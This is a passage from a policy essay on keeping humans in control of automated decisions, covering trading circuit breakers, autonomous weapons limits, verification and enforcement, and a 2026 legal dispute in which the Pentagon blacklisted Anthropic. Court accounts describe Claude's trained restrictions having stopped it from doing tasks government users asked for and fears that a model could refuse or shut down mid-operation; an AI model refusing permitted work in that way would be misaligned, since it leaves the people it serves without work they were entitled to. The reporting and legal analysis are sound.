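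Bell attributes the rule's failure to vague principles and the pressure of war. The pressure is a plausible cause, but the rule was not especially vague. It required a submarine to surface beside its target, giving up its main protection. A rule that a drone must wait for an officer's approval could fail in the same way when the enemy is jamming the radio link. Bell would let weapons that have lost contact respond by themselves in limited ways, under strict conditions programmed in advance.

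### Trading faster than anyone can think

Stock exchanges had to deal with machine speed before most armies did. On 6 May 2010 an American asset manager set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the regulators' report, the program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. It finished in about twenty minutes, while an earlier sale of that size, done partly by hand, had taken the firm more than five hours.

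High-speed traders' programs bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster, although there were few new buyers. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, a program set to sell 9% of volume goes from selling 900 a minute to 2,700. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, and shares in some large companies briefly traded for a cent. Prosecutors later also blamed fake orders from a trader in London.

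At 2.45 that afternoon the futures exchange's computer stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and then recovered. Five seconds was too short for anyone to make a considered judgement, but none was needed then because the exchange's staff had decided long before what would trigger a pause and how long it would last.

Regulators spread that idea quickly. Within five weeks of the crash, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had approved automatic pauses for individual shares. In November 2010 it adopted a rule it had proposed before the crash. The rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes. The SEC could move fast because Congress had already given it the power to make such rules and the exchanges it supervised could apply the pauses to everyone trading on them.

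Such a rule offers little protection if a firm applies it badly, as the broker Knight Capital showed in 2012. That summer a technician copied new trading code to seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth. On 1 August that server ran a function Knight had stopped using years earlier, and it kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had been filled. Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into about four million trades in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

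Knight's staff were in the loop throughout, but their involvement helped very little. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails about the fault, but it didn't mark them as urgent alerts, and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Knight had a capital limit, but had not connected it to the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating. At the average rate of loss, an automatic stop at $5 million would have halted trading in about half a minute. The SEC fined the firm $12 million.

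EU rules that have applied since 2018 are more specific. A trading firm must cap the price, value and volume of its orders before they reach the market. It must be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once, and its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. After a strategy has repeated a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated employee switches it back on. That last rule is relevant to Knight's case, because the firm's ruinous losses came from repeating orders that each looked small enough to be harmless.

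All these rules move human judgement earlier. Somebody has to work out how much the firm can afford to lose and write down a limit while there is time to think, and the machine then works within it.

### Missile defence and drone swarms

Armed forces can copy much of this. The law could require a ship's captain, before switching on automatic defences, to limit the speed and course of the objects they may fire at and to bar them from firing into sectors where airliners fly. The limits could lapse at the end of each watch, so that the next officer has to check the air traffic again before renewing them. Deciding early loses less here than in most other cases because a missile has nobody in it, though an officer might still fail to recognise the pilot of a misidentified aircraft.

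But a trading system that stops is usually safe, whereas a ship's defences that stop during an attack may let a missile through, so legislators can't require them to hold fire whenever there is doubt. If an attacking drone swarm stops, it generally only misses a target, so the trading rules fit it much better.

Suppose an army sends forty armed drones to hunt troop carriers, and their shared software mistakes a certain model of school bus for one. A limit of one attack per drone would still permit forty attacks on buses. If the whole swarm instead had to stop after five attacks until an officer looked at the footage and switched it back on, the fault could cause only five attacks before someone checked. This swarm-wide limit resembles the limit on attacks that the experts in Geneva removed from their draft. The army would likely object that if the enemy jammed the radio, nobody could switch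 the swarm back on, and the remaining thirty-five drones would crash unused.

Mistakes in drone attacks are also harder to undo and to detect than mistakes in trading. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but deaths from an attack cannot be reversed. An exchange's computer also records the exact price of every trade, while a drone's software can only estimate what is on the road from camera images. A limit on the number of attacks or hours of flight will therefore work more reliably than one that depends on what the software identifies.

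The largest difference between markets and war is that an exchange can stop all the traders. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, has warned of a "flash war", in which two armies' systems react to each other faster than either government can follow. No third party could impose a five-second pause on them. Each side could limit how far its own systems may escalate without an order, but it would have to trust the other to do the same.

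### Ways to keep up

The easiest remedy is to write laws about the decision and leave the technology out. France's 1978 law took this approach, as did the rule on proportionality. Legislators don't have to rewrite such laws as technology changes, but the wording doesn't make the law clear any sooner, because much of its meaning comes from courts. The EU's highest court did not rule on a credit score until 2023.

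Another approach is to put the principle in the main text and let a body that can act faster set the details. The AI Act lets the Commission add uses to its high-risk list, though only within fields that the Act already names. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can also amend its annex of controlled chemicals more easily than the treaty itself. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, they added the family of nerve agents used in the attack to the annex within about twenty months. A protocol on autonomous weapons could list its maximum flight times in such an annex. Governments that do not trust each other will hesitate to hand over that power, and those that blocked the word "negotiate" would presumably be the most reluctant.

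Review clauses require legislators to revisit a law on a fixed date. Under the AI Act, the Commission must check every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. Such clauses help when nobody would otherwise remember to update a law, but lobbyists also know the date in advance, and the firms a law restrains are likely to be better prepared for its revision than the loan applicants it protects. A review clause is safer if the old duties stay in force until legislators agree on new ones.

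Temporary bans change who benefits from delay. In Geneva, a government that doesn't want a treaty can block one by prolonging the talks. If deployment were banned until governments agreed on rules, the same government would have a reason to finish negotiating. Getting every army to accept such a ban is as hard as getting the treaty, but one country can start with its own ban. In 1992 the US Congress stopped exports of anti-personnel mines for one year and later extended the ban. Other countries followed with bans before the campaign for a treaty had made much progress.

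Employers and armies can follow Pope Leo's call to slow the adoption of AI without a treaty or statute, by waiting before they rely on a new system. Waiting helps with Collingridge's dilemma because people can learn what a technology does while it is still easy to change course. But waiting also harms people. If Kleinberg's estimates for New York are roughly right, a city that delays better bail software for five years keeps people in jail whom it could safely have released. An army that waits while others do not may lose soldiers as a result.

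A legislator can reduce that drawback by slowing the risky uses more than the others. Under the EU's trading rules, a firm that deploys a new algorithm must first set limits on how many securities the algorithm trades, on how many markets, and for how much money. An army could similarly introduce targeting software in stages, using it against ships on the open sea for a year before using it near a town. However, an army that was losing a battle for a town would be tempted to use the software there before the year was over.

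## Whether armed forces and companies can be made to comply

Even a clear law passed in time won't restrain an army that is losing a battle, or a platform that saves money by not using reviewers, unless someone can detect violations and penalise them.

### Where armies escape the law

The EU's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules on human oversight of software, but they do not protect people on military target lists. Article 2(3) excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act applies to an image-recognition program that a firm sells to both an army and a police force, but not to one that only compiles target lists.

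The Act's preamble gives two reasons for excluding military AI: national security is the responsibility of each member state, and international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI also leaves out national defence. But governments are discussing international rules on autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva. Russia or the United States alone can block any text there, so the talks may never produce the rules that European legislators have left to international law.

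### Looking inside a weapon

Human control leaves no physical trace for inspectors to check, as chemical weapons and nuclear warheads do. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can take a sample from a storage tank and test it for nerve agent. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile. But two identical drones may differ only in a setting that makes one of them wait for an operator's approval, and an army could show inspectors that the setting was on, then turn it off across the whole fleet the next day. Governments also have a good reason to keep the code secret, because an enemy who knew how a drone recognises tanks could disguise its own tanks.

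In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking the attacks instead of the weapons. An army would keep a sealed record of each attack, showing who approved it and on what information. It would then compute a short code, called a hash, from the record and give only the code to an international body. The code would reveal nothing about the attack, but any later change to the record would produce a different code. If the attack killed civilians, investigators could demand the record and check whether anyone had changed it.

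This would catch an army that rewrote its records after a scandal, but not one that recorded a false approval at the time, or an officer who approved a strike without reading the file. An army might also leave some attacks out of its records, and investigators would need wreckage or witnesses to discover them. Limits on time and area are easier to check from outside, because a drone that strikes seven hours after launch has broken a two-hour limit whatever its software was doing.

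### The argument from competition

Sparrow expected an army that kept people in the loop to be at a disadvantage against one that didn't, and he thought this made voluntary promises unreliable. Some opponents of binding limits go further and argue that no government will obey even a treaty if obeying it means losing a war.

A simple model of a country with a single rival shows when the argument works. The numbers are invented and represent the value of each outcome to that country.

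| | The rival keeps people in the decision | The rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| The country keeps people in the decision | 3 | 0 |
| The country does not | 4 | 1 |

The country gains by removing people whatever the rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps people, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival removes them. The rival faces the same choice, so both remove people and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by keeping them. Trust doesn't help, because the country would remove people even if it were certain that the rival would keep them. Only a threat of punishment could change its choice. Many governments that joined the 1925 ban on poison gas made such a threat, reserving the right to reply in kind if an enemy used gas first.

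Now suppose that removing people while the rival is restrained is worth 2 instead of 4, because autonomous forces sometimes start unwanted fights or shoot down friendly aircraft. The country then prefers restraint if the rival is restrained too. Let p be the probability that the rival keeps people in the decision. Restraint is worth 3p and removing people is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one half. Verification can therefore change the decision, for example if inspections raise p from 40 to 60 per cent.

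The dispute therefore depends on how much an army gains by removing people, and the war in Ukraine offers some evidence. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised drones' success in hitting targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Usually, a pilot still picks the target, and software steers the last stretch after jamming has cut the link. Most of the gain came from automating the flying while a person still chose the target. This weakens the competition argument in the case of single drones, but less so for large swarms or missile defence, where there may be too many targets for anyone to choose among.

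### Leaving the landmine treaty

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty. They said Russia's war on Ukraine had changed the threat to them. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012. Poland has announced plans to make such mines again.

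These withdrawals are good evidence for the competition argument, because governments that had supported the ban gave it up when they felt threatened by a neighbour outside it. But they gave the six months' notice the treaty requires, so the law bound them until they left. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. More than fifty countries once produced anti-personnel mines, and only about a dozen did by 2024. The ban has lasted much better among countries that don't expect an invasion.

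The treaty's drafters foresaw that governments would want to leave in wartime. If a country is fighting when its notice period ends, its withdrawal takes effect only after the war. Ukraine could not leave in time to use mines lawfully, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the text does not provide for suspension. Other members objected but had no practical way to stop it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could copy the wartime clause, but a government at war would probably respond as Ukraine did.

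### Nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, the leaders of two rival powers, met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A month later Congress passed section 1638 of the annual defence act, which declares a US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

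The Lima statement has not become a treaty and provides for no inspections. The American provision is law, but it states a policy and sets no penalty. Congress did not pass a stricter 2023 bill that would have barred the government from spending money on any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control.

The commitments may still hold, because each government has its own reasons to keep them. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. A government that left that judgement to a machine would risk its own cities. Nuclear weapons therefore resemble the second version of the model, in which restraint is worthwhile even without much trust. An army gains far more from drones that fire by themselves, so the Lima statement is weak evidence that governments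 would accept a similar promise about drones. The statement also covers only the final decision. A president with ten minutes to respond to a persuasive software warning could keep formal control and still have little chance to exercise judgement.

### Anthropic's two refusals

Where the law sets no limit, a software supplier can try to set one in its contract. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most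 of them but kept those two prohibitions.

Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet do it reliably and mistakes could be grave. This objection is closer to Huq's technical reason for excluding machines than to Pope Leo's moral one, and it would no longer apply if the model became reliable enough. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

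Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memo that the company might disable or alter the model during an operation, and wrote that it had asked for an approval role. He later explained that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a prohibition. If that account is right, the worry is reasonable, because an officer under attack can't wait for a company to answer a call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

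On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with up to six months for the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The war on Iran began the next day, while Claude was still built into Maven.

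Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a different court. Government lawyers then described the ban more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

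### Two courts and two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had not given it a hearing first. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. She also thought the government's conduct did not fit its stated fear, since Michael had written to Amodei the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close here", and agencies were discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model. Lin blocked the designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. A week later a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite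 Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one on 25 September. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The dispute about the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

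The two courts' findings about the software are compatible, because a company may have trained a model to refuse certain tasks even if it cannot access the model after delivery. But the courts gave different weight to past refusals. Lin noted that one well-known refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

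The laws also differ. The one before Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the one before Katsas concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, says the majority held that bad intent was unnecessary and that what Anthropic does mattered, "not *why* Anthropic does it".

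Judge Karen Henderson dissented on that point. She read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, which would exclude a company that states its terms openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, any supplier able and willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable counts as a risk. Her reading fits the context of "manipulate" better, since the word is listed alongside sabotage, malicious functions and extracting data. The majority can answer that when a commander's software stops working, the harm is the same whatever the supplier intended.

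The courts contradict each other on free speech. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, while Lin held that it had retaliated against the company for its criticism. Michael's memo supports both readings, because it lists the contract terms and the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the factors that raised the risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,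 expects the full court to agree to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Until a court decides otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the second law.

### When a contract stands in for law

Anthropic's terms were clearer on autonomous warfare than anything governments have agreed in Geneva, but they were a weak substitute for law. They bound only Anthropic's customers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic also could not see how the military used Claude, and Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The Pentagon, for its part, complained that it could not be sure what the model would do. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a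 fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Such terms are also open to a democratic objection. Voters did not choose Amodei, and another company might use its contract to forbid something most voters want. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that the president and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". That is a fair reason for a company not to have the last word, but the president and the secretary need not decide the matter alone, because Congress could write both of Anthropic's prohibitions into a statute.

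A contract for "all lawful uses" makes the content of the law much more important. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, so the phrase covers any such weapon that passes the directive's reviews. If the Pentagon relaxes the directive, the contract will allow more even though its wording stays the same.

### Voluntary promises

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter says "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The White House said on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. None of these measures requires that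 a person make particular decisions, so an auditor could find that a company follows all its own procedures even if its software chooses targets or dismisses drivers.

Such promises can still have some legal effect. The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's false public statement as deception, so a firm that falsely claimed to have an auditor could face a case. But the commission would have to bring that case, and it is under the same president.

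On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It has no agreed text yet, so it does not reserve any decisions for humans. Burnham said he was worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, and a compact about that might not cover target lists or account closures. The G20 also works by consensus and includes Russia and the United States, so the wording on human control could be weakened, as it was in Geneva.

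### Fines, lawsuits and inspectors

Regulators can fine companies. The law firm DLA Piper counted about €5.9 billion in fines under the GDPR between May 2018 and January 2025. But the campaign group noyb calculated that only 1.3 per cent of cases before European data protection authorities ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023. Ireland's authority, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, had collected less than 1 per cent of the billions of euros in fines it had imposed by the end of 2025, mainly because the companies were appealing.

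A large fine may therefore deter less than it seems to. Suppose a platform would save €150 million over five years by not employing reviewers, at €30 million a year, and risks a fine of €825 million, about the size of Uber's. If it cares only about money, it will obey only if it thinks the chance of being fined is above 18 per cent (150 ÷ 825). Catching more firms would be a cheaper way for regulators to change that calculation than raising the maximum fine.

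Some firms pay fines and continue the practices that led to them. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery platform Glovo, €2.6 million, partly over software that ranked riders and could exclude them from work. In October 2022 a 26-year-old Glovo rider, Sebastian Galassi, died after a collision during a delivery in Florence. The platform then automatically sent him a message that his account was closed for breaking its terms. The authority investigated again and in 2024 fined Foodinho €5 million.

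In Spain, labour law eventually had more effect on the same platform. Labour inspectors fined Glovo €79 million in September 2022 and about €57 million the following January for treating riders as self-employed, but it continued to do so. Spain had meanwhile made it a crime, punishable by prison, to impose such arrangements on workers who are really employees. In December 2024, the day before Glovo's founder was due to testify in a criminal investigation, its owner announced that the Spanish riders would become employees. The timing suggests that holding managers personally liable can bring about compliance when fining the company has not, though it doesn't prove that fear of prison led to the decision, and the fines were also mounting.

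Private lawsuits can reach practices that regulators miss. In the United States, Derek Mobley sued the company Workday for discrimination, saying its software had screened him out of more than a hundred jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge let his age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over forty. Many American workers can't bring a case like this against their own employer, because their contracts require them to take disputes to private arbitration individually. Public inspectors are a weak substitute, since the US Labor Department's wage division had roughly 600 investigators in 2025, or one for about 270,000 workers.

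Regulators have the most trouble enforcing rules against companies with little presence in their territory. Clearview AI, an American firm that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet, has received fines of €20 million or more from authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands. It denies that the GDPR applies to it, has no office in the EU, and has little there for the authorities to seize.

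Even with these failures, civilian law is easier to enforce than the law of war, because a government has authority over the company. It can demand the company's records and freeze its bank account. It can also impose the same duty on the company's rivals, which removes much of the competition argument, because a platform that must employ reviewers loses little if its competitors must employ them too. No one has that kind of authority over the large military powers. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued warrants for two Russian commanders over attacks on Ukraine's power grid, on charges that included causing excessive harm to civilians. Russia is not a member of the court and has not handed them over.

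Victims of an air strike depend largely on the courts of the country that carried it out for compensation. In 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered a strike on fuel tankers, which killed dozens of civilians. The federal prosecutor later examined the strike, and relatives of the victims sued in Germany. In 2016 Germany's highest civil court ruled that the law on compensation for wrongs by officials does not cover military operations abroad.

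A Dutch court was more willing to look at the evidence when it considered a 2007 air strike in the Chora valley in Afghanistan, which hit a family's walled compound and killed about twenty people. In November 2022 it held that the Netherlands had not shown enough grounds for treating the compound as a military target, and had to compensate the survivors who had sued. The Amsterdam judges required a similar justification from Uber, but the family in Chora waited fifteen years for the ruling. A law requiring armies to record who approved each attack, and on what evidence, would help other families prove such a case if the country's courts agreed to hear it.
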